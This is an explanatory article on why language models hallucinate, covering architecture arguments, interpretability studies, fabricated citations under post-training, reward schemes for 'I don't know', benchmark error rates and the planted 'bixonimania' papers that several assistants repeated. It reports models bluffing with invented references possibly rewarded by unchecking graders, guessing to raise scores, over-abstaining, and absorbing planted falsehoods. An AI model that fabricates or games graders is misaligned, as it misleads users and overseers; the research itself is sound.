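A window long enough to reach "She" would have to cover eight words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 100 million possible two-word contexts and 10³² possible eight-word ones, so almost none of the eight-word contexts would occur in training. A transformer avoids the problem because attention can connect "her" directly with "She". The network's design is at fault here, since a different design trained on the same sentences can get them right.

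Blaming the transformer for miscounted letters on the same grounds would require showing that opt is high for transformers. R1 suggests that it is low when the model can write out its steps. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied the harder case, in which a transformer must give the count immediately. They gave small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and recorded the next token. The right count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time, and the models did little better. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1 whatever the word.

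Datta and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to read the count from the network's internal values, and found that the information was present in the early and middle layers. They also copied internal values from one run into another to see which parts affected the answer. Some components in the last layers lowered the probability of the right count. A classifier can pick up information that the network doesn't use, so the study doesn't prove that the models had worked out the answer. But its results make hidden letters an incomplete explanation for the miscounts, and point to a bad fit more than an inability to represent the answer.

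### The argument that transformers must hallucinate

In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make the much broader claim that the transformer makes hallucination unavoidable, and that additions such as retrieval can mask the problem but never solve it. Following the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they argue that people understand language through living in a world of time, purposes and consequences, whereas a transformer only relates tokens to other tokens. For example, if a user writes that Aristotle learned about celestial motion from Galileo and asks how this influenced his philosophy, a model may fluently explain the influence, although Aristotle died almost nineteen centuries before Galileo was born.

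A transformer can decline to answer by producing the tokens for "I don't know." This counters the argument that it has no way to decline because it writes one token at a time and must always produce another. Kalai and colleagues add that people also produce one word at a time.

A better version of this premise is that a model can't take back an early mistake and so goes on to defend it. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) examined 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with further errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. However, inserting a different wrong fact reduced further errors about as much, and when the researchers asked the questions separately, the models got only 2 of 111 right. An early claim clearly affects the rest of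 the answer, but these models were not building on a mistake despite knowing the correct fact. The questions were obscure, so the result may not hold for familiar facts.

**Self-attention** compares tokens in a transformer and blends information from the relevant ones. Ackermann and Emanuilov claim that this blending suppresses contradictions and so keeps the text coherent even when it is false. But the blending is a weighted sum, which does not force the next sentence to agree with the user. A transformer can learn to correct a user by replying that Aristotle lived long before Galileo, and Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that current leading models are less likely to make the mistake of agreeing. They credit reinforcement learning and retrieval, which they regard as filters over an unchanged flaw. But reinforcement learning changes the transformer's own weights, so if it removes the error,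 the design did not require it.

The pretraining objective broadly rewards text that resembles human writing, whether or not it is true. As with the invented birthdays, this applies to networks of any design.

According to Ackermann and Emanuilov, human feedback during fine-tuning rewards polished answers and penalizes refusals. Where that happens, developers can change the rewards without changing the transformer architecture.

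Of the four premises, only the one about self-attention is specific to the transformer. Even if all four were true, they would explain why a transformer can produce fluent falsehoods but would not show that it must. Treating every improvement as merely hiding the underlying flaw also makes the claim very hard to test, because no number of correct answers could count against it.

### A mechanism is not necessarily a design fault

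Researchers can sometimes find the internal activity that leads to a false answer, but this doesn't show that the network's architecture is at fault. Everything a network does has some internal mechanism, including its correct answers. Similarly, finding the page of an address book that contains a wrong phone number doesn't show that the book was badly designed.

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that affects whether it answers a question or declines. They studied features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. By default, some features push the model towards replying that it can't answer, but features for familiar names suppress this refusal. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers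 artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

The mechanism fails when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper by other people. This helps explain why an assistant may admit ignorance about someone obscure but invent details about someone moderately famous. The error doesn't show that the transformer design is at fault, because the same network correctly refused to answer about Batkin. Better training might make refusal depend on whether the model knows the fact, rather than whether it recognizes the name.

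Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched for individual neurons linked to hallucination in six models. They sampled ten answers from each model to each of many trivia questions, and kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. They then trained a classifier to tell right answers from wrong using as few neurons as possible, and it needed fewer than one in a thousand. In Mistral-7B, a classifier using these "H-neurons" identified hallucinations in new trivia answers with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for one using the same number of random neurons. The method also worked on most of the other tests, although in Llama-3.1-8B it did worse than random neurons on questions about things that don't exist.

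Gao and colleagues next turned the H-neurons up and down. Turning them up generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers under pressure and obey harmful instructions. The researchers interpret the neurons as promoting compliance in general.

To find out when the H-neurons acquired this role, the researchers applied the classifiers to the corresponding base models. The classifiers still predicted hallucinations there, and in most models post-training had changed the H-neurons less than other neurons. This is evidence that part of the problem starts in pretraining. Because pretraining involves the transformer, its training data and its objective together, the result doesn't show which of them is responsible.

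Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on two four-billion-parameter models, using stricter labels. The neurons again predicted hallucinations, very well on biomedical questions but only modestly on general web questions. However, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B closely tracked other neurons that the classifier had not selected. Resampling the training data changed the selection considerably, and another standard type of classifier ranked mostly different neurons at the top. The method finds neurons that predict hallucination, but it can't show that hallucination happens in those particular neurons.

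The causal effects were also small. Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues count this as support for a causal role because the drop was statistically significant. But if these neurons produce hallucinations, switching them off should make answers more accurate. The test measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the neurons affect compliance, as Gao and colleagues reported.

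Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, likewise found the signal spread over many neurons and several neighboring layers. When they selected the top 20 neurons using different parts of the data, only 4 appeared every time. The signal may also vary with the task. Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, found that true and false answers were easier to separate inside the network for questions with a single right answer than for summaries.

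### Same data, different designs

To isolate the effect of the network's design, researchers would have to train different designs on the same data, with the same tokens and about the same number of parameters, then give them the same post-training with the same rewards. The closest test, by Sadi and colleagues, compared base models of similar size from two families, Pythia and Mamba, trained on the same collection of text with the same tokens. Pythia models are transformers. Mamba models are state-space models, which have no attention and instead update a running summary of the text as they process it.

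They first asked the largest pair 200 obscure questions from SimpleQA. Each model answered three correctly, and both gave false answers to the same 182 questions. Removing attention did not prevent these errors, though the questions were so hard that a small difference would not have shown up.

The designs differed sharply when the error was in the text the model had to read. Sadi and colleagues placed a false statement, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia," among unrelated true ones and measured how often each model repeated it. The table leaves out the smallest pair of models because they often couldn't read the statement at all.

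| Pair (parameters, Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia repeated the falsehood | Mamba repeated the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million / 370 million | 94.6% | 50.8% |
| 1 billion / 790 million | 97.3% | 70.9% |
| 1.4 billion / 1.4 billion | 96.4% | 29.4% |
| 2.8 billion / 2.8 billion | 95.5% | 76.3% |

These figures are for texts of 31 lines. The gap remained for facts that both models in a pair had given correctly without the text, so it wasn't simply due to Mamba having learned more facts. The larger Mamba models could also usually repeat a planted fact that was true and new to them.

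This is evidence that design affects distorted answers, but it doesn't clearly show a fault in the transformer. The prompt began with worked examples that told the model to answer only from the text, so a model that repeated the planted statement was following instructions. In a shop's assistant, the same tendency makes the model use the shop's return policy instead of a more common one from its training data. State-space models such as Mamba are also known to be worse than transformers at recalling details from a text, and Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that Mamba may have read the planted line less reliably when it conflicted with a stored fact. The model families also differ in other parts of their design and in their training settings.

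Diffusion language models offer a test of another design choice, generating text from left to right. They start with a sequence of blanks and fill it in over many steps, in any order. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compared two of them with similar conventional models, using versions without post-training where possible. On short factual questions, 95.1% of the answers that the diffusion model LLaDA-8B attempted were false, against 85.9% for LLaMA-3-8B. The figures were 92.5% for Dream-7B and 89.1% for its conventional counterpart, Qwen2.5-7B. The diffusion models were also more likely to accept questions about things that don't exist.

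The Dream comparison is more informative because Dream's developers started from Qwen's trained weights. But they then trained it further to work by diffusion, which may have damaged some of its knowledge, and Guo and Tan call their attempt to isolate the design "best-effort". Guo and Tan suggest that current diffusion models do worse partly because they can't revise a token once they have filled it in. If so, these models share the weakness that critics attribute to left-to-right writing.

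*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that describe pictures. Dimple, a diffusion model, mentioned absent objects substantially more often than LLaVA-Next, a conventional model trained on the same data. Running Dimple in a style closer to left-to-right writing reduced the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture from 19.6% to 16.2%. This changed only how the trained network generated its text, so neither the training data nor the rewards can explain the improvement.

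None of these experiments gave matched designs the same rewards, and post-training may affect some designs more than others. *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (2024) compared transformers with recurrent and hybrid models, which carry a summary of the text forward as Mamba does. Across many tasks, neither group hallucinated more often overall. At small sizes, the recurrent and hybrid models were often more faithful to their sources, but they gained much less from added size and from instruction tuning, a form of post-training. A difference between two base models, like the one between Pythia and Mamba, could therefore shrink or reverse once developers turn them into assistants.

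## Fabricated citations: ignorance or a trained habit of guessing

Post-training may teach an assistant to bluff, and invented references are a good test of this. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) cites studies in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of the references in its answers to academic questions and GPT-4 fabricated 18%.

The usual explanation is that the model doesn't remember a suitable reference, so it writes something that looks like one. Naboulsi tests a rival explanation, that post-training has taught models to supply references whether or not they exist, because the people and programs that grade answers seldom check the references. If this is right, different training should reduce fabrication without teaching the model any new facts. Ignorance would instead call for more knowledge or a search tool, though even legal research tools that search a database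 of cases still give false answers.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's confidence in an answer is only 10%, its expected score is 0.1 points for giving that answer and zero for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on such a test, however low the model's confidence, because some answer always has a better than zero chance of being right.

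Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench uses an AI grader to mark replies out of ten. An unhelpful reply scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations can score 5 or 6, so a false answer may still score higher than "I don't know". They argue that benchmark scores shape the models, because developers use them to choose training data, designs and algorithms.

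A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model is right with probability p, it can expect p − (1 − p)L points from answering. This is better than the zero points for abstaining only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table applies the formula to a model that is 60% sure:

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if more than this sure | Expected score for answering when 60% sure |
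|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A test can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining instead of deducting points for errors. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing, the model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

### Telling models the scoring rule

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions, with and without stating the scoring rule. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers conflict. The table shows the average score per question.

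| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, because it removes some right answers along with the wrong ones. But when each error loses a point, the check raises all four models' scores. Most of this gain comes from the penalty itself, since the check also raised scores when the models weren't told the rule (GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.28). Stating the rule also made the models more selective about what they answered, and raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 without any check.

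The models abstained more as the stated penalty for an error rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. Models guess partly because they haven't been told the penalty for an error. Stating the rule fixes that, but they also guess because they overrate their own answers.

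Kalai and colleagues also compared GPT-5-mini and o4-mini with and without an instruction to guess. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. When told to make its best guess, it abstained on 1.5%, got 21.8% right and got 76.7% wrong, which is almost ten more wrong answers for every additional right one. The older o4-mini, which rarely abstains, got more questions right than GPT-5-mini without the instruction (20.6% against 16.0%) but slightly fewer with it (20.2% against 21.8%).

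These experiments show that ordinary tests favor models that guess. Because the experiments changed the prompt and the scoring but not the training, they don't show that such tests caused the habit of guessing.

### Citations before and after post-training

In a study published in November 2026, Naboulsi followed models through post-training to see when they start to fabricate. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis methods before querying any model, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as a prediction.

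The study uses 900 questions, split equally between US federal court cases, scientific papers and medical research. Each subject has 100 questions of each of these kinds:

- **Known:** the right citation is a prominent work, such as a Supreme Court decision with at least 100 later citations.
- **Obscure but real:** the right citation exists, but other works have cited it only 2 to 49 times.
- **Unanswerable:** no right citation exists. Naboulsi made up these items and discarded any that closely resembled a real work in the databases.

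If fabrication were only a matter of ignorance, models should behave about the same on the obscure questions as on the unanswerable ones, because they are unlikely to remember obscure works. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on the obscure questions, where a real reference exists, the model probably can't recall it, and an invented one looks just as good to a grader who doesn't check.

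The main analysis covers twelve open-weight checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. For two sizes of Llama 3.1 and one of OLMo 2, Naboulsi tested the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (in which it imitates example answers), the model after preference training (in which it learns to favor answers that graders prefer) and the final release. Every checkpoint answered every question with four prompts, for 43,200 answers in all. One prompt contained only the question. Another also requested at least two academic citations. A third included a statement that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. The fourth requested an answer about as long as the citation prompt would produce, without mentioning sources.

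Software extracted 40,840 citations from the answers and looked them up in legal and academic databases. An AI judge with web access then examined those the databases had not confirmed. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it contained at least one false citation, and as honest if it contained no citations.

On the obscure questions, the share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases. But it rose about as steeply on the known questions, contrary to the prediction that the rise would be concentrated on the obscure ones. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi then added three more checkpoints, which raised that chance to 83%, and still found no such concentration. If anything, fabrication rose slightly less steeply on the obscure questions, though it still rose from 8.1%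 to 44.8%.

Most of the increase in fabricated answers came early in post-training. Compared with the base model, the odds of a fabricated answer were about 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times as high after preference training, with no further rise in the final release. In supervised fine-tuning, the model only imitates examples and receives no reward, so a reward for answers that look well sourced can't directly explain the largest part of the increase.

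The base models' low fabrication rates are also partly misleading. These models seldom cite anything, so they would fabricate few citations even if they knew little. Only 5.3% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76.3% for the final release.

### The effect of asking for sources

Naboulsi's clearest result comes from changing the prompt while leaving the model alone. These are the shares of answers with a fabricated citation, averaged over all three kinds of question:

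| | Plain question | Request for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The difference between the two changes was 47.8 points. It was similar in all three subjects, ranging from 42.5 points for law to 48.9 for medicine. Including the three extra checkpoints reduced the difference to 41.5 points but barely changed the increase in post-trained models.

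The fall in base models is less reliable. The main analysis included only three base models, and they mostly stopped citing when the prompt asked for sources. In a fourth, Qwen2.5-72B, the figure rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much as it did in post-trained models. Naboulsi has no explanation for this.

Requests for citations increase fabrication only partly because they produce longer answers with more room for references. When asked only for a long answer, post-trained models fabricated citations in about 45% of their answers, which is more than with the plain question but about 28 percentage points less than with the request for citations. Telling models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation reduced the share of answers with any citation from 67.7% with the plain question to 31.9% across all twelve checkpoints.

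### Obedience or reward

Naboulsi answers the question in the paper's title with "possibly, but not proven". The main rival explanation is that the models were following instructions, as post-training teaches them to do. If a user asks for two citations and the model can't look any up, it can comply only by writing them from memory, and where its memory is poor they will be false. This can happen even if no grader ever rewarded a fake reference. The timing fits this explanation well, because models first learn to follow instructions during supervised fine-tuning. The test for length doesn't rule it out.

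Naboulsi's way of counting fabrication also enlarges the effect. An answer counts as fabricated if it contains at least one false citation, so a model that gives three references has more chances to fail than a model that gives one. In the analysis of fifteen checkpoints, asking for citations multiplied the odds of fabrication by a factor 6.75 times as large in post-trained models as in base models. With the number of citations held constant, that ratio was 2.28. Much of the effect, but not all of it, therefore comes from models citing more.

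Another experiment suggests that the reward explanation is possible. Naboulsi trained a simple grader on surface features of answers, such as the number of citations and whether the journal names looked plausible, but gave it no information about whether the cited works existed. The grader preferred the final OLMo 2 model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, barely better than chance. A grader that counts sources without checking them would therefore reward the models that fabricate most. The experiment doesn't show that any developer used such a grader.

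Ignorance doesn't fully explain fabricated citations either. Given one real and one fabricated citation, a classifier using the internal activity of a post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model identified the fabricated one 89% of the time. As with the H-Neurons, this shows that a signal exists, but not that the model uses it or knows that a citation is false. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on the citations, so the signal seems to be specific to the task.

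The exact rates are less reliable than the differences between them. Only Naboulsi labeled the citations used to check the automatic verdicts. In a sample of 150, about 78% of the citations that the software and the AI judge classified as fabricated were fabricated, and they caught about 78% of the fabrications. The database checks had also counted some false citations as real. The 47.8-point difference was 33.5 points before Naboulsi corrected for this. All the models were open-weight, with at most 72 billion parameters, so the study can't establish how often ChatGPT or Claude invents a reference.

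### Changing the reward for "I don't know"

To separate obedience from reward, researchers have to change the reward during training. Naboulsi did not do this, but several other teams have for short factual questions. Most use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

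*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two rewards within this procedure. The two-valued reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The three-valued reward gives 0 for "I don't know". If half of a model's attempts at a question are wrong and the other half abstain, the two-valued reward scores them all −1, so the model learns nothing from them. With the three-valued reward, the abstentions score above average and become more likely. If one attempt is right, both rewards score it higher than abstaining.

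They trained two small models on questions from one benchmark and tested them on four. The results below are averages for questions the models had to answer from memory, and the last column covers responses that were neither right nor wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| With the two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
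| With the three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before this training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| With the two-valued reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| With the three-valued reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The two-valued reward led both models to give more right answers and more wrong ones, because they stopped abstaining. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by more than half, but it also cut some right ones. The two versions of each model differ only in the reward for abstaining, so the results are strong evidence that rewards can create or remove a habit of guessing.

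Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, this time giving Llama retrieved documents. With a reward of −0.5, it abstained on 15.4% of questions and got 26.9% wrong. With a reward of 0, it abstained on 24.0% and got 19.4% wrong, and with +0.5, it abstained on 33.7% and got 15.8% wrong. Because abstentions rose and errors fell with each increase in the reward, the result is hard to attribute to an accident of a single training run.

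Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers had the worst results. It raised wrong answers from memory to 75.2% in Llama and 78.7% in Qwen, and both models stopped abstaining. Every training example contained an answer, even for questions the models couldn't answer, so the models learned to answer everything. This matches the timing in Naboulsi's study. Because a model can learn to guess by imitation alone, "a trained habit" describes the problem better than "reward hacking".

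How a reward scores "I don't know" matters more than how many values the reward has. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, reduced guessing with a reward of 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. Since "I don't know" contradicts nothing, it earns as much as a right answer. A second term in the training keeps the model close to its original behavior so that it doesn't abstain from everything. In Qwen3-8B, the share of wrong answers to short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. The model was still about as accurate as before when told to make its best guess, so the training had changed its willingness to answer more than its knowledge.

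### When models abstain too much

Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University study by the lead author of the H-Neurons work, describes an "abstention trap" in the three-valued reward. Early in training, the model fails many questions, so a large share of the groups of answers contain only wrong answers and abstentions. These groups push the model towards abstaining before it has learned which questions it can answer. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", they all score the same and the model stops learning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 64 questions at a time, soon abstained on everything. Larger batches prevented this, but accuracy still dropped early in training.

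The trap reduced right answers even in runs that finished. On NaturalQuestions, a standard set of factual questions, the three-valued reward cut Llama's wrong answers from 55.3% to 11.5%, but its right answers also fell from 38.7% to 34.9%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up abstaining on 83.0% of the questions, and its right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

KARL makes the reward depend on what the model can currently do. If at least one answer in the group is right, abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining earns +1. Training begins with a stage in which half the questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, to encourage the model to try. After training, Llama got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, and Qwen got 26.3% right and 24.2% wrong. Both models answered more questions correctly than before training but gave more wrong answers than with the fixed three-valued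 reward, so whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

When Gao and colleagues used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, even though the second stage would have rewarded abstention. A reward can strengthen only behavior that the model still produces, and this model no longer produced any "I don't know" answers. This is a problem for developers who train for accuracy first and hope to add caution later.

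The fixed reward also determines how sure a model must be before it gains by answering. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, point out that with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, a model that is right with probability p can expect 2p − 1 from answering, so it gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. The formula from Kalai and colleagues gives the same threshold for a penalty of one. A medical assistant might need a much higher threshold. Pan and colleagues instead adjusted the incentive to abstain according to how often the model's attempts at each question were right. This beat the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 sets of test questions, and they trained each model just once.

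All these experiments used models with about eight billion parameters or fewer, and mostly short questions with a single right answer. Other AI models graded most of the answers. The experiments show that training can produce or remove guessing in models of this size, but none measured invented references.

### Error rates of current models

Some developers and testers now use scores that penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, consists of difficult factual questions about subjects including law, health, business and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Earlier in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33, according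 to Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, although the current version of the test, introduced in October 2026, has dropped questions that had become too easy.

Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score of 67 therefore implies that it gets about 12% wrong and abstains or answers only partly on the remaining 9%. It gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate, which is easy to confuse with the share of all answers that are false.

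Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Neither is among the top three entries by net score, which are all versions of Claude Fable 5.2 with scores of 64 or more. With so few wrong answers, the Gemini models can have answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly, and must have declined to answer roughly a third or more. LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest rate, 8%. Judging by its name, it has only 1.7 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model, so it presumably stores far less knowledge than Claude.

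This pattern fits the incentive account better than ignorance alone. If lack of knowledge were the only cause of false answers, the most knowledgeable model should not be so much more likely to guess than a tiny one when it lacks the answer. The tendency to abstain clearly varies separately from knowledge, as it did when Wei and colleagues changed the reward. But we can't tell from the scores how Google or Anthropic trained these models, and a difference in rewards is only one possible reason for the gap.

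Greater knowledge has also reduced errors. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 had 57% accuracy and a net score of 20, which implies that it got 37% of the questions wrong, or about 86% of those it didn't get right. If Claude Fable 5.2 guessed at that rate, it would get about 18% wrong instead of 12%. Knowing more therefore accounts for roughly 19 points of the 25-point fall in wrong answers, and guessing less accounts for the other 6. This split is approximate because the two models come from different companies and took different versions of the test.

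A net score that subtracts one point per error still rewards guessing when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. If each error subtracted three points, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 43 instead of 67, and a model with a 4% hallucination rate could beat it with only half the questions right.

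## A fake disease: assistants that repeat false documents

An assistant that never guessed would still give false answers if its documents were false. In 2024 a team led by the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden tested this by publishing papers about an eye disease that doesn't exist.

### Bixonimania

The team named the disease bixonimania. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and darkened skin around them, caused by blue light from screens. The name first appeared in March 2024 in a post on the blogging site Medium. In late April and early May, the team posted two papers that looked scholarly on a preprint server, a website where researchers share work that no journal has reviewed.

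The papers contained deliberate signs that they were fake. The disease's name ends in "-mania", which only psychiatrists use, so it makes no sense for an eye disease. The lead author supposedly worked at Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, but neither the university nor the city exists. The acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a lab aboard the USS Enterprise. The listed funders included the University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, which was credited for its work in "advanced trickery".

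Several assistants presented bixonimania as a real disease. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. La Nación (2026) reports that Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, put its frequency at one person in 90,000, and that ChatGPT helped users work out whether their symptoms matched. According to Smithsonian Magazine, ChatGPT might still suggest bixonimania in 2025 to someone who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. Several assistants began to give correct answers after *Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026.

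Some of these answers are better evidence than others that the planted texts influenced the models. A model asked about bixonimania by name might invent a description without having seen the papers, since models often fabricate details about concepts that don't exist. "Intriguing and relatively rare" would fit almost any invented disease. The mention of blue light is stronger evidence, because nothing in the name suggests it. Perplexity's figure is evidence only if the planted texts contained it; otherwise Perplexity hallucinated it. The best evidence is that ChatGPT gave the name in response to symptoms alone. A model is very unlikely to coin the same word by chance, so the planted texts were a cause of that answer.

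### Training data or live search

A false document can reach an answer by two routes. Osmanovic Thunström was counting on one of them, the training data. In a Scientific American interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that developers take most of their training text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's huge collection of web pages. If the collection includes a false paper and a developer trains on it, the network may learn the paper's claim and repeat it without internet access.

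The other route is live search, in which the assistant retrieves the paper when a user asks a question. The network can then repeat the claim even if the paper was not in its training data.

A model is more likely to learn a falsehood in training if it appears many times, because neural networks are bad at remembering isolated facts. The Pravda network, a group of websites that spread Russian disinformation, repeats its claims often enough for this to happen. According to *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or more than 17,000 articles per claim. An assistant that searches the web may repeat a falsehood from a single page if that page ranks highly. A page about an invented disease easily ranks highly, since at first no honest page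 mentions the disease.

The bixonimania answers may therefore have come from search more than Osmanovic Thunström intended. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the ruse did not take long to work, whereas a new page usually takes months to reach users through training. Search could also explain the corrections after the *Nature* article, although developers may have fixed the answers by hand. By 2025, newer models could also have learned about the disease in training.

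The simplest way to tell the routes apart is to turn search off and ask again. It also helps to know the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains no new text. Suppose an assistant names bixonimania when given only the symptoms:

| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Training data ends before March 2024 | Should not happen | The name came from search |
| Training data includes the planted papers | The name came from training | The name could have come from either |

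Published cutoff dates are approximate, and post-training can add later text, so an answer in the "should not happen" cell would be a reason to doubt the stated date.

Changing a distinctive detail in the planted paper would help resolve the ambiguous cell. Suppose the paper gives a frequency of one in 90,000, and the researchers later change the online copy to one in 70,000. An assistant that gives the new figure within days must have found the live page. One that keeps giving the old figure either learned it in training or has an old copy in its search index. Researchers would need a new fake disease for this test, because models trained since April 2026 have probably learned that bixonimania is a hoax.

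Citations are weaker evidence that a document caused a false answer. TechBriefly (2025) describes a fabricated news report that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". Six assistants repeated the story as fact, and several of them cited Pravda network sites. The links show that search had found the false pages, but not that the assistants would have answered correctly without those pages, since the models might also have learned the story in training.

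### More searching and fewer refusals

NewsGuard regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. The Decoder reports that the share of responses repeating the claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while refusals to answer fell from 31% to zero. The share of responses debunking the claims must therefore have risen from 51% to 65%, so false answers and corrections replaced the refusals in roughly equal numbers.

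Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that during that year developers gave the chatbots web access and made them answer more questions. Either change could have increased the number of false answers. The experiments by Wei and colleagues showed that discouraging models from abstaining can increase false answers without any new documents, so NewsGuard's figures can't show how much of the rise came from false web pages.

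The figures also overstate what an ordinary user would see, because NewsGuard poses as three kinds of user: a curious person, someone who asks leading questions to support a false claim, and a propagandist who wants help spreading it.

### Full Fact's test before and after corrections

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, came closer to an experiment. From February 2026 its staff asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutral questions about false claims just before publishing their own corrections. They found 39 major errors in five months. A few days after publication, some of the answers were right, often citing Full Fact, while others were still wrong. The count doesn't show how often these assistants are wrong in general, because it isn't a rate and covers only claims that Full Fact had chosen to debunk.

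One of the fakes was an AI-generated picture of a broken window in a Ryanair cabin, which spread after a passenger was nearly sucked out of a plane. Most of the models called it real. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane* points out that the picture didn't match real photographs of the damage.

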